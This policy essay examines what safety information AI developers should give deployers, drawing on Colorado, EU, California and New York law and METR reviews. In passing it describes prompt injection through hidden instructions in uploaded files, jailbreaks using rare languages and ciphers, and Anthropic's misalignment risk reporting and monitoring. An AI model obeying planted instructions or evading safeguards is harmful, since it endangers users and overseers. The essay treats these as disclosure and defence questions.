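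Even the 2024 list fell short of full safety documentation. Developers had to describe how they had evaluated a system, but the text did not expressly require them to share the results. The 90-day notice covered only discrimination, so a developer that discovered invented deadlines would not have had to report them unless they affected a protected group more than others. An assistant that only answered questions was exempt if its use policy prohibited discriminatory or harmful content. The benefits firm would therefore probably have received nothing, while a county office that used AI to decide claims would have received all the required documentation.

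The first version of *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) had a separate duty requiring developers of general-purpose models to explain to deployers their models' capabilities and limitations, training methods, main design choices and what they had designed the models to optimise for. The developer section that the legislature passed doesn't include this duty. The EU form reserves the training methods and optimisation aims for authorities.

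Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts that Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed the 2024 Act, and that he later set up a working group to revise it. Technology companies, business groups and some consumer advocates kept pressing for changes, and the law firm Alston & Bird also notes steady criticism from business. In August 2025 the legislature, which could not agree on amendments, postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

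According to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* (2026), xAI sued on 9 April 2026, and the US Department of Justice filed its own complaint on 24 April. The department argued that the disclosure requirements compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment, that the discrimination rules made companies take account of race and sex, and that compliance was too burdensome. Three days later, a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado's attorney general that suspended enforcement. Legislators introduced the replacement bill on 1 May, and Polis signed it on 14 May.

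No court had decided whether the Act was constitutional, so its repeal is poor evidence that a state can't compel technical documentation. Most of the repealed provisions also concerned other things, such as the duty to prevent discrimination and the assessments required of deployers. But the legislature removed the evaluation item when it could have kept it, and opponents could raise the forced-speech argument again against any American documentation law. McDermott expected xAI and the department to challenge the replacement too.

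The new Act is better for deployers in one respect, because it requires developers to tell them directly about material updates. These include changes to a model's parameters or default settings that are likely to affect its performance in its intended use, so the rule would cover many unannounced changes. It applies from 1 January 2027, but only to developers that market or supply a system for consequential decisions. A company that supplies a component is exempt if others build it into such a system without its knowledge. So a developer of a general-purpose model that stays out of the welfare market will often owe nothing, even though the Act names public benefits among the decisions it covers.

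The argument over detail continued in October 2026, when the privacy group EPIC and two allies urged the attorney general to strengthen the draft rules, while business groups asked for more time.

### The cost to small developers

Complaints about burden contributed a good deal to the replacement of the 2024 Act, but the size of the burden is unclear. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) complains that Colorado's officials had published no quantitative analysis of what the replacement's rules would cost. This is a fair objection, and it applies both to general claims that documentation is cheap and to claims that it is ruinous.

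The 250 hours needed to check 3,000 conversations come to roughly three minutes per customer for a developer with 5,000 customers, and about 21 hours per customer for a developer with twelve. In the second case, the customers might do better to run their own tests. A small developer also sees few failures that its customers don't, so it has little of the advantage that justifies the duty.

This suggests scaling the duty to the number of customers. Chae and colleagues suggest tiers based on training computation, test scores or scale of deployment, and the last fits the statistical argument best. Colorado's replacement has no such tiers. It applies to organisations of any size, including nonprofits (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*).

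Another way to limit the cost is to require developers to disclose only what they already know, so that they pay for writing but not for testing. But this rewards developers for not testing, since a developer that has run no tests has nothing to report. Part 6 of the safety card partly addresses this by listing what the developer hasn't tested. The list takes a few sentences to write, and it lets a deployer choosing between two models see that one developer tested form-filling and the other didn't.

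### Long documents and false comfort

Some critics doubt that anyone would read all this documentation. The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argued in 2011 that mandatory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform people and can crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues, who take the objection from them, reply that such failures mostly concern consumers, whereas the readers of model cards are technically capable.

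That is true of a bank but doubtful for a three-person benefits firm, which may have one programmer and no one who knows what "preference imitation" means. Chae and colleagues accept that a card shouldn't overwhelm its readers, yet theirs has dozens of boxes. The useful column in the sample document is under 300 words because each entry gives one behaviour, the condition under which it occurs and its rate. A developer with 200 such entries could publish them as a searchable list, and the firm could look up "forms" and "dates" and ignore the rest. The heritage section is harder to defend on these grounds, because few small firms could use it for much beyond deciding which languages or topics to test first.

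False reassurance is the more serious worry, because developers write their own cards and can choose which results to include. A developer that ran twenty tests might publish only the five that went well. Chae and colleagues admit the problem and mention "safetywashing", the practice of publishing safety measures that look impressive without making anything safer. They recommend outside audits and checks by the sites that host models. Requiring developers to list every test they ran, including those with unpublished results, would also make selective reporting easier to spot.

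Honestly reported numbers can mislead too. A firm that reads "2 in 400" may skip its own tests, although its instructions and users differ from the developer's and its own rate may be quite different. But the useless entries don't prevent this either, since a firm that has been told nothing may assume that all is well. Evidence on whether deployers with fuller documents have fewer accidents would settle the matter. Chae and colleagues list this kind of measurement as future work and suggest comparing misuse rates across well and poorly documented models. Until somebody does it, the case for full documentation depends on the arithmetic and on common sense about what a firm can do with a specific warning.

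### Open-weight models and unknown users

It makes sense to require the maker of an open-weight model to publish its model card, but not to notify every deployer, because the maker usually doesn't know who they are. It can put the card on the download page, where every new user can see it.

Safety documentation can be lost or become outdated when a model is copied. Someone may fine-tune a model and upload the result without its card, or with a card that no longer describes it. Chae and colleagues address this by rewriting Apache 2.0, the most common licence among the open models they studied, to require anyone who passes the model on to include its card and state there if they have changed the model. They also suggest machine-readable cards with digital signatures, which could follow a model from copy to copy, but leave this for future work.

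Faults found after release are harder to communicate. The developer can correct the model card, but a firm that has already downloaded the model has no reason to check the page again. The review date on the card helps a little. The model itself hasn't changed, though, so the firm's own test results still hold.

The rewritten licence keeps the usual disclaimers. The maker supplies the model "as is", with no warranty, and accepts no liability for damage unless the law requires it. If the firm relied on a figure of 2 in 400 from the maker's document and the true figure was 40 in 400, it would have no claim against the maker under the licence.

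## The view that contracts and liability should decide

A developer that isn't liable for wrong figures has little reason to get them right. Supporters of the third position think the law should make developers liable for such errors but otherwise not regulate disclosure. The developer and the deployer would agree on what information the product needs, and whoever caused harm would pay for it.

The case for this view is that developers and deployers each have information the other lacks. Schnurr, who gives the strongest version, points out that a deployer knows its users and how the parts of its product interact, while the developer knows about coming updates and newly discovered risks. The benefits firm needs to know about invented deadlines, a firm that summarises X-ray reports needs quite different information, and a legislator would struggle to write one list that serves both. Schnurr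 therefore wants the EU's guidance to set out principles, with worked examples that show one acceptable way to comply without ruling out others.

He also warns that suppliers who find the duty to share information "uncertain or excessive" may stop supplying firms that build high-risk systems, and that the loss would fall on fields such as medicine, where AI could do a lot of good. Schnurr gives no example of a supplier that has withdrawn. The worry about uncertainty also counts against his own approach, because a fixed list would be more certain. To reduce the uncertainty, he proposes that the AI Office explain which kinds of information each legal requirement normally calls for. He accepts that even imprecise thresholds may be better than leaving the question open.

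Schnurr's publisher, CERRE, states that it works with the "strictest academic independence", that its members bear no responsibility for the paper and that the views are the author's own. But its corporate members discussed the draft in closed meetings, together with regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups. Microsoft, one of the companies behind the series, both supplies and resells AI, so it stands to gain from some of the recommendations, especially the one that lets suppliers opt out. However, Schnurr also proposes limits on opting out that a supplier would probably not have asked for.

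### Written agreements for high-risk systems

EU law already relies on contracts for high-risk AI systems. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the provider of such a system to make a written agreement with any company that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers that release tools or components to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are releasing a general-purpose AI model. The maker of an open general-purpose model therefore still needs an agreement with a firm that builds a high-risk system on it, even if Article 53 excuses the maker from writing documentation.

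The 2026 amendments made the duty stricter. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* reported during the negotiations that parliamentary officials wanted cooperation duties to apply to model developers and carry penalties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the final text of the amendments, added the words "AI model" to Article 25(4) and made breaches of that paragraph punishable by fines. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

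The benefits firm's assistant is probably not high-risk, so the firm that sells a welfare office a tool for deciding claims is a better example here. Schnurr proposes what a supplier may need to share for each requirement the Act places on high-risk systems. The right-hand column applies his categories to the claims tool.

| Requirement | What the supplier may need to share | For the claims tool |
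|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Intended purpose, types of risk found, measures taken, scope of testing | Whether the developer has ever tested the model on eligibility decisions |
| Data (Article 10) | Type and general content, quality checks, bias correction, known gaps and the results of bias tests where available | Whether the data contains much text in the applicants' languages |
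| Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Article 15) | Average performance and how it varies, triggers that make it worse, test methods, possible faults and vulnerabilities, patches | A warning that accuracy drops for applicants with seasonal income |
| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Newly found risks and limits, changes of purpose, updates, answers to the provider's questions | Notice that a new version refuses more questions about disability |
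| Serious incidents (Article 73) | Incidents connected with the model, including those in other firms' products, and any corrective measures or recall | News that the same model misjudged claims at another agency |
| Record-keeping (Article 12) | Whether the supplier keeps logs, and access to the relevant ones | A record of what the model received and answered in a disputed case |

This goes well beyond the EU's form for downstream providers, and includes the triggers for poor performance and incidents at other customers. A developer that followed the whole table would hand over much of what Chae and colleagues want on their safety card, but only to firms with high-risk products. Schnurr calls these categories initial proposals, and he leaves four requirements for later, including human oversight and technical documentation.

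He would also let suppliers refuse requests that are broad, speculative or unrelated to a specific obligation under the Act. The more a component shapes the risks of the finished system, the more the provider may ask about it. For a claims tool built around one model, the provider could justify asking the model's developer many questions and the search engine's supplier only a few.

Schnurr thinks a good agreement should have the provider ask about matters specific to its product and the supplier volunteer news that the provider couldn't know to ask for, such as an update that changes the risks. This improves on the Code of Practice, under which the provider has to request anything beyond the standard form. Schnurr also wants providers to report incidents to the developer whose model caused them, and he wants each agreement to cover what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide what it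 promised.

The weakest part of the proposal is its scope. Schnurr would apply Article 25(4) only to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. He would also let suppliers rule out high-risk uses in their terms of service, unless they marketed their product for such uses or knowingly accepted them. Unlike Article 25(2), Article 25(4) contains no such opt-out. If regulators accepted Schnurr's reading, a developer could exclude high-risk uses by adding a sentence to its acceptable use policy, and the claims firm would have to find another model.

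The problem would be worse for open models. A firm that downloads one accepts a licence and may never communicate with the maker, so there would be no contract "concerning that system" and the maker would owe nothing. That is hard to reconcile with the Act's text, which specifically keeps open general-purpose models inside the duty. Firms that rent a model through a cloud platform have a similar problem, because their contract is with the platform. An earlier paper from CERRE (2025) described such platforms as intermediaries that the Act "barely contemplates".

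### Later dates and missing templates

Article 25(4) does not apply yet. The amendments postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring and decisions about public benefits, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to the law firm Cooley. Legislators explained in the regulation that technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

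The claims firm may have longer than that. If a system is already on the market when the rules begin to apply, they cover it only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A tool that a welfare office buys in 2027 could therefore run until the summer of 2030 without any agreement between its maker and the model's developer. Replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change, though, and most firms will want to do that long before 2030.

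The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements, but it appears not to have done so by early December 2026. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission also planned guidelines for 2026 on responsibilities along the value chain, but these do not seem to have appeared either.

Several related contract templates exist. In March 2025 an EU community of public buyers updated its model clauses for buying AI systems, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. The welfare office could use these in its contract with the claims firm, but the model's developer would not be a party to that contract. The European Commission's *Recommendation on non-binding model contractual terms on data access and use* also offers model terms for sharing data and for cloud services. Among private templates, SCL's *EU AI Act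 Contractual Clauses* (2024) include a clause on third parties that supply providers.

Templates would save small firms legal fees and give both sides a starting point that the stronger party hadn't written. Sanchez-Graells argued in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that trustworthy AI needs "much more" than model clauses. He was writing about public buyers, which usually have more leverage over a supplier than a three-person firm has over the developer of a leading model.

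### How liability could produce a warning

Liability is supposed to give developers the motive that contracts do not. In the sample document for the benefits assistant, an added instruction cut the number of deadlines the assistant invented from ten or eleven a month to one or two. If each invented deadline costs an applicant €200, the nine avoidable errors cost €1,800 a month, or €21,600 a year. Across 100 similar firms, the total is €2.16 million a year. A developer that had to pay this would readily spend €20,000 on finding the fault and warning its customers, but without liability it would need some other reason to do so.

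The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, partly creates such a motive. It applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product whether the customer installs it or uses it online. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness.

That person can sue the maker of the finished product, the maker of a defective component, or both. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes the victim. For the benefits assistant, the firm would be the product's maker and the model would most naturally count as a component, though no court has yet had to decide this. The developer could then owe money to people who had never heard of it.

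A component maker has a defence if the defect comes from the design of the product around the component, or from the product maker's instructions. This gives developers a good reason to disclose their models' flaws. If a developer has told the firm that its model invents dates when it has none, and the firm releases the assistant without a fix, the developer can blame the firm's design. That argument is much weaker if the developer kept quiet.

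The rules on evidence add some pressure. Once a claimant shows that a claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. Claimants would obviously ask for internal test results. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

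But the victim gets this evidence only after they have been hurt. The Directive gives the firm no right to see the developer's tests before launching its product.

The larger gap is in the kinds of harm the Directive covers. It applies to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and loss of data, with exceptions for business property and business data. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as an applicant's loss of three months of food aid because of an invented deadline. The €2.16 million in the example would fall almost entirely outside it. The Directive therefore gives developers a strong reason to warn a company that builds a medical assistant, but very little reason to warn the benefits firm. In 2022 the Commission made a companion proposal that would have made evidence easier to get in fault-based claims under national law, which can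 cover other kinds of loss, but it announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

### The American duty to warn

The Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American product liability law that many state courts draw on, treats a product as defective if reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without them. That includes risks the maker should have foreseen but didn't, so a developer can't protect itself simply by not testing its model.

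In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), an asbestos case, the California Supreme Court held that a supplier could meet its duty to warn if it gave its direct buyer adequate warnings and reasonably relied on the buyer to pass them on. Applied to AI, this rule would give a developer a reason to send the benefits firm a specific warning about invented deadlines. A general warning such as "May generate harmful content" would probably not be adequate.

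Under the component-supplier doctrine, by contrast, the maker of a sound general-purpose part is not liable when somebody else builds a dangerous product with it, unless the maker took a substantial part in integrating it into the design. A model that thousands of firms rent looks a lot like such a part. The doctrine could lead a cautious developer to avoid involvement in customers' projects, although under the Restatement's commentary, technical advice alone doesn't count as substantial participation.

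*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of the doctrine for AI. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had used Character Technologies' chatbots, died by suicide. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge treated the chatbot app as a product for claims about its design, and let Garcia pursue Google as a component maker because she alleged that it had helped integrate its models into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the allegation was true. The ruling shows that a company further up the chain can't count on an early dismissal, but the two companies had an unusually close relationship, and a developer that merely sells API access has a better defence.

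Purely financial loss is also a problem here, because American product liability law generally leaves it to contract and to claims such as negligent misrepresentation. Those claims tend to be brought against the deployer. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia treated the advice of Air Canada's website chatbot as the airline's own and ordered the airline to compensate a passenger whom the chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares.

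Liability can also make companies less willing to talk. After a serious accident, the developer and the deployer may blame each other in court, and their lawyers will tell them to say as little as possible. Schnurr concedes that voluntary cooperation may break down after an incident, "precisely when it matters most", and thinks those cases may require mechanisms beyond contract.

### What small customers actually get

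The argument so far assumes that the deployer can negotiate. The Future of Life Institute's *Can we rely on information sharing?* (2023) tested the claim that firms with legal duties would refuse to buy from developers that didn't inform them. It examined the terms of OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic and Inflection AI in October 2023. All five supplied their services "as is", disclaimed warranties of quality, reliability and accuracy, and excluded most types of damages. The paper's table shows that four limited their liability to $200 or less, or to the price the customer had paid.

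Four developers' terms required a customer that broke the rules to cover the resulting claims against the developer. Anthropic went furthest and asked customers to cover nearly any claim connected with their use of its models, even if they had broken no rule. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation. Some of the documents it reviewed were general terms of use that a large business customer would have replaced with its own contract, but that a small firm would have had to accept unchanged.

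In November 2023 OpenAI promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over its models' output, and Anthropic announced a similar promise the following month. These promises are some evidence for the contract view, since the developers accepted a risk that worried their customers. But they are a kind of insurance and give customers no information about the models. Neither company promised accurate answers. As of 2025 the standard business terms of both still offered the service largely "as is" and generally capped liability at what the customer had paid over the previous twelve months.

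The disclaimer weakens the developer's incentive to warn more than the cap does. If the benefits firm pays €500 a month, a twelve-month cap limits its claim to €6,000, below the €21,600 of harm in the example. With 100 such firms the developer would still risk €600,000, enough to justify spending €20,000 on a warning. But the firms can claim only if the developer has broken a promise, so a developer that disclaims any promise of accuracy risks almost nothing.

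Contracts can discourage good documentation. Software suppliers often promise that a service will match its documentation. Under such a clause, a customer could enforce a statement like "2 in 400" but not one like "may make mistakes", so a lawyer for the developer would prefer the vaguer one. A contract could avoid this by making the developer liable for reporting its tests dishonestly or carelessly, and leaving the deployer to bear the risk that an honest result doesn't hold in its own product.

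Schnurr acknowledges that differences in power and information may stop the parties from resolving everything by agreement. Competition between developers helps a little, since a firm can choose the developer with better documentation if it can tell which one that is. A bank can also insist on test results before it signs, while the benefits firm simply accepts the standard terms. Under a purely contractual system, how much each deployer knows therefore depends largely on how much it spends.

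Article 25(4) corrects some of this for high-risk systems, because a developer that refuses to make an agreement risks a fine. But a small provider might still sign whatever the developer offers and find out during an investigation that it lacks the information it needs.

The EU's Data Act makes unfair terms about access to data unenforceable when one business has imposed them on another. The European Parliament's 2023 version of the AI Act would have given similar protection to small firms and start-ups that buy components for high-risk systems, but negotiators left the provision out of the final law.

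## The view that sensitive findings belong with regulators and auditors

Supporters of the fourth position think that some safety information is too dangerous, or too valuable to competitors, to give to thousands of customers. They would have developers send it to a regulator or an independent auditor and give everyone else a summary.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers publish high-level or redacted summaries about the models they use in their own research. Developers would share sensitive details with regulators and trusted third parties through the secure channels that auditors already use. Facts that are sensitive only for a while, such as which family a new model belongs to, would go to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay.

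### How disclosure could help attackers and rivals

Anyone who obtained the developer's record of hidden instructions that work on its model could paste one into a payslip to try to make the benefits firm's assistant submit a false claim. Retraining the model to ignore an instruction takes far longer than the seconds needed to copy it.

Confidentiality agreements wouldn't keep a record of sensitive findings secret if thousands of customers had it. Suppose each of 5,000 customers has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking the record in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^5000, or 99.3%, and the first leak would come after about ten weeks on average. If only five auditors had the record and each was equally likely to leak it, the chance would be 0.5% a year.

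Facts that look harmless can help attackers too. The sample document's note that all the safety training was in English would also help an attacker choose which languages to try. In 2023 researchers at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards by translating harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic and other languages that are rare in training data.

The worry about trade secrets mostly concerns methods. A developer's private tests show what it wants its next model to be good at, and a rival that obtained the questions could train on them, which would make the rival's scores nearly meaningless. Charnock and colleagues also warn that details of how a developer divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy to competitors.

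This objection is weaker for test results. Any paying customer can measure how often a model invents a deadline, and American trade-secret law generally doesn't protect what others can readily find out by proper means. A developer might reply that results that take 250 hours of checking can't be found out "readily". Sometimes a developer may just want to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues accept that summaries can't remove the risk that a regulator will find a company's practices worrying, but think the company is better off knowing.

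The best evidence for this view comes from tests by government specialists. Anthropic and OpenAI gave testers from the British and American governments access to non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that detect forbidden content. According to Charnock and colleagues, the testers found several ways round them, including hidden instructions, requests in cipher and "universal" jailbreaks, which work on almost any question. The companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards. A benefits firm using those models was therefore better protected without needing to know the details.

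### Four levels of disclosure

A developer can disclose a fact to the public, to customers who promise confidentiality, to auditors who check its claims, or to regulators, who can compel it to act and can compare reports from several companies. The table sorts the facts the benefits firm needs by who could put each one to use.

| What the developer knows | Public | Customers under confidentiality | Auditors | Regulators |
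|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model invents deadlines | Trigger, rate and the instruction that reduces it | Nothing further | All test questions and marked answers | Nothing, unless people come to serious harm |
| The model obeys instructions hidden in uploaded files | A general warning | Affected versions and file types, and settings that reduce the risk | The wording that works | The wording, and whether criminals are using it |
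| A new version is coming | Notice on the day of release | Advance notice, with the test results that changed | Full results for both versions | Changes that raise serious risks |
| Training taught the model to guess | The fact that it guesses | A workaround | What the training rewarded | The same, on request |
| The model failed at a housing agency | The fault, without the agency's name | Early warning, if their products are similar | The incident log | A full report, if the harm was serious |

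Most of what the firm needs is in the first two columns. It can do without the wording of attacks and the details of training, as long as somebody tells it about the conditions and the workaround.

Cloud companies already use the confidential level for security audits. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant describes and tests a company's security controls, and the company shows the report to customers who agree to keep it private. Customers learn whether the controls worked without learning how to break them. Someone auditing an AI developer could similarly confirm that its customer documentation matches its internal results.

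### What California and New York require

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice on governing advanced AI. The resulting paper, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), takes no position on any particular bill. It proposes a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies would publish information about their systems to standards that policymakers set, and outside evaluators would check the safety claims.

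Bommasani and colleagues argue that published information helps consumers, the public and future policymakers make decisions, while evaluators need legal protection to test what companies don't disclose. Reports of harm after release go to authorities that can act on them, because even perfect safety policies can't prevent every bad outcome. Bommasani and colleagues also list "downstream impacts" among the areas where too little information is available, along with data acquisition, security practices and testing before release. This gap would make deployers a valuable source of evidence, but it doesn't settle what safety information they should receive.

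The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that California's SB 53 adopts key elements of this advice. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties.

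Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a transparency report with each new model. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, these reports cover the model's capabilities, intended uses, risk-assessment results, third-party evaluations and safeguards. Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow.

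The state receives more information than the public does. Large developers send its Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office, normally within 15 days. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, the maximum civil penalty is $1 million.

A deployer gains a little from this. The benefits firm can read the transparency report for free, wherever it is based, and learn the model's intended uses, the restrictions on its use and the languages it supports. But the risk assessments cover only catastrophes, defined as events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Invented deadlines fall far short of that, even if thousands of people each lose a month of food aid because of them. Like any member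 of the public, the firm can report a critical incident to the office, but it has no right to hear about incidents at other firms. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary of incidents once a year.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* records that Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states. New York came closest to copying it when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's text. The act is due to apply from 1 January 2027. Large developers must publish their safety frameworks and report incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish annual reports. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York regulators will learn of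 a serious incident sooner than California's would, but developers still won't have to report it to the benefits firm.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

The federal government has asked developers to bring in auditors voluntarily. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed an accord with President Trump. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

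The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

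According to the White House statement in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This matters to the benefits firm, whose assistant operates government websites. But none of the commitments with set dates obliges a company to show customers what its auditor finds. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason not to be too harsh. Microsoft and Amazon, through which many deployers rent models, are not signatories.

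Government secrecy has critics too. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), dated 9 September, urged Trump to publish the voluntary framework under which federal agencies review frontier models, and objected to a confidential process. Deployers also have a reason to want the framework published, because if a developer advertises that its model has passed a federal review, the claim is of little use to a customer that can't find out what the review covered.

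### What a public risk report left out

Most readers would see only a summary, so this position depends on summaries being reliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, can check this for Anthropic's recent reports because it has read both the public and private versions.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that misalignment in the company's models, meaning a tendency to act against their developer's intentions, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who reviewed the report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, also judged that the risk was probably low. However, they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples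 that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So a member of the public would have reached roughly the right overall verdict but thought too highly of one of the safeguards, which is a problem for deployers because they depend on the safeguards. However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, in what they describe as a relatively lightweight review, so they couldn't check the company's account against its raw records. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they changed no conclusions, but outsiders might never hear of a review that a company had blocked.

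Redaction doesn't always matter this much. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where noted.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

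*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report on how much AI speeds up research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was consistent with that figure but conveyed more confidence than Anthropic had.

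Public reports can still contain bad news. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its filters against bioweapons requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. The company had also downgraded its February verdict.

Auditors could make summaries more reliable by adding one sentence on whether the withheld evidence would make a reader more or less confident. METR already has the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. A sentence such as "the unpublished examples lowered our opinion of the monitoring" would also tell readers how that material affected the findings, without revealing an attack or a trade secret.

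### Warning deployers without arming attackers

Deployers can reply that informing a regulator doesn't change the settings of their products. Suppose the developer tells an official in Sacramento that hidden instructions in payslips can take over its model. The official can't change the benefits firm's settings and probably doesn't know the firm exists. The government testers' discoveries helped deployers because the developers could fix the filters themselves. If only the deployer can apply the fix, telling only a regulator leaves the product exposed.

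A developer can often describe a weakness by its conditions and remedy, and leave out the method of attack. Software companies do this routinely. Their security advisories name the affected versions, the severity and the update or setting that deals with the problem, usually without the attack code. Many researchers who find a flaw give the company 90 days to fix it before they publish. An advisory for the benefits firm might read:

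> Version 4.1 may obey instructions hidden in uploaded PDF files. The risk is greatest when the model can also submit forms. Extract the text first, pass on only the fields you need, and make the applicant confirm every submission. Version 4.2 reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The firm could act on the advisory within days. An attacker would learn little from it, because it is common knowledge that hidden instructions can work on language models, and the advisory doesn't contain the wording that works on this model.

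More specific advisories are riskier, because a precise description of what triggers a fault speeds up an attacker's search as well as the firm's testing. This is a good reason to tell customers first. If the advisory leaked after ten weeks, careful firms would already have changed their settings, though careless ones would be worse off than before. A software update usually removes a flaw, whereas a new version of a model may only make it rarer, so an advisory about a model could stay useful to attackers for much longer.

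Deployers cannot fix some weaknesses. If a jailbreak extracts instructions for making a weapon, the benefits firm has no setting that would help, and telling 5,000 customers would add risk without protecting anyone. Such findings belong with regulators and government testers, and the American judgment against Microsoft made a comparable exception for security details.

However, the security argument doesn't apply to most of what the benefits firm wants to know. Invented deadlines, guessed incomes and new refusals to discuss disability harm honest users, and an attacker would gain almost nothing from learning about them. California and New York leave these facts out of their reporting requirements because their laws concern catastrophes, not for security reasons.

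Regulators could also pass warnings on, as they do in aviation. When the US Federal Aviation Administration finds an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft, it sends operators an airworthiness directive that sets out the problem, the required action and the deadline. An airline can replace a faulty part without seeing the manufacturer's design files. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act makes its state office responsible for warning the firms that build on a model. The EU's AI Office can demand a developer's test results but has no duty to pass them on to deployers.

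## What developers disclose when no one compels them

Deployers could manage without warnings from regulators if developers already told them what they need to know. Supporters of the contract view expect developers to do roughly this, because a developer that hides its model's faults should lose customers to one that doesn't. Researchers have measured how much developers publish, and a series of incidents in 2026 gives some idea of how quickly they report problems.

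### Thirteen companies, 100 questions

The broadest evidence is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment led from Stanford. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions. Of these, 34 are about what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 are about the model itself, and 36 are about how people get and use it. A company earns one point for each question it answers adequately in public. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then object or publish more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

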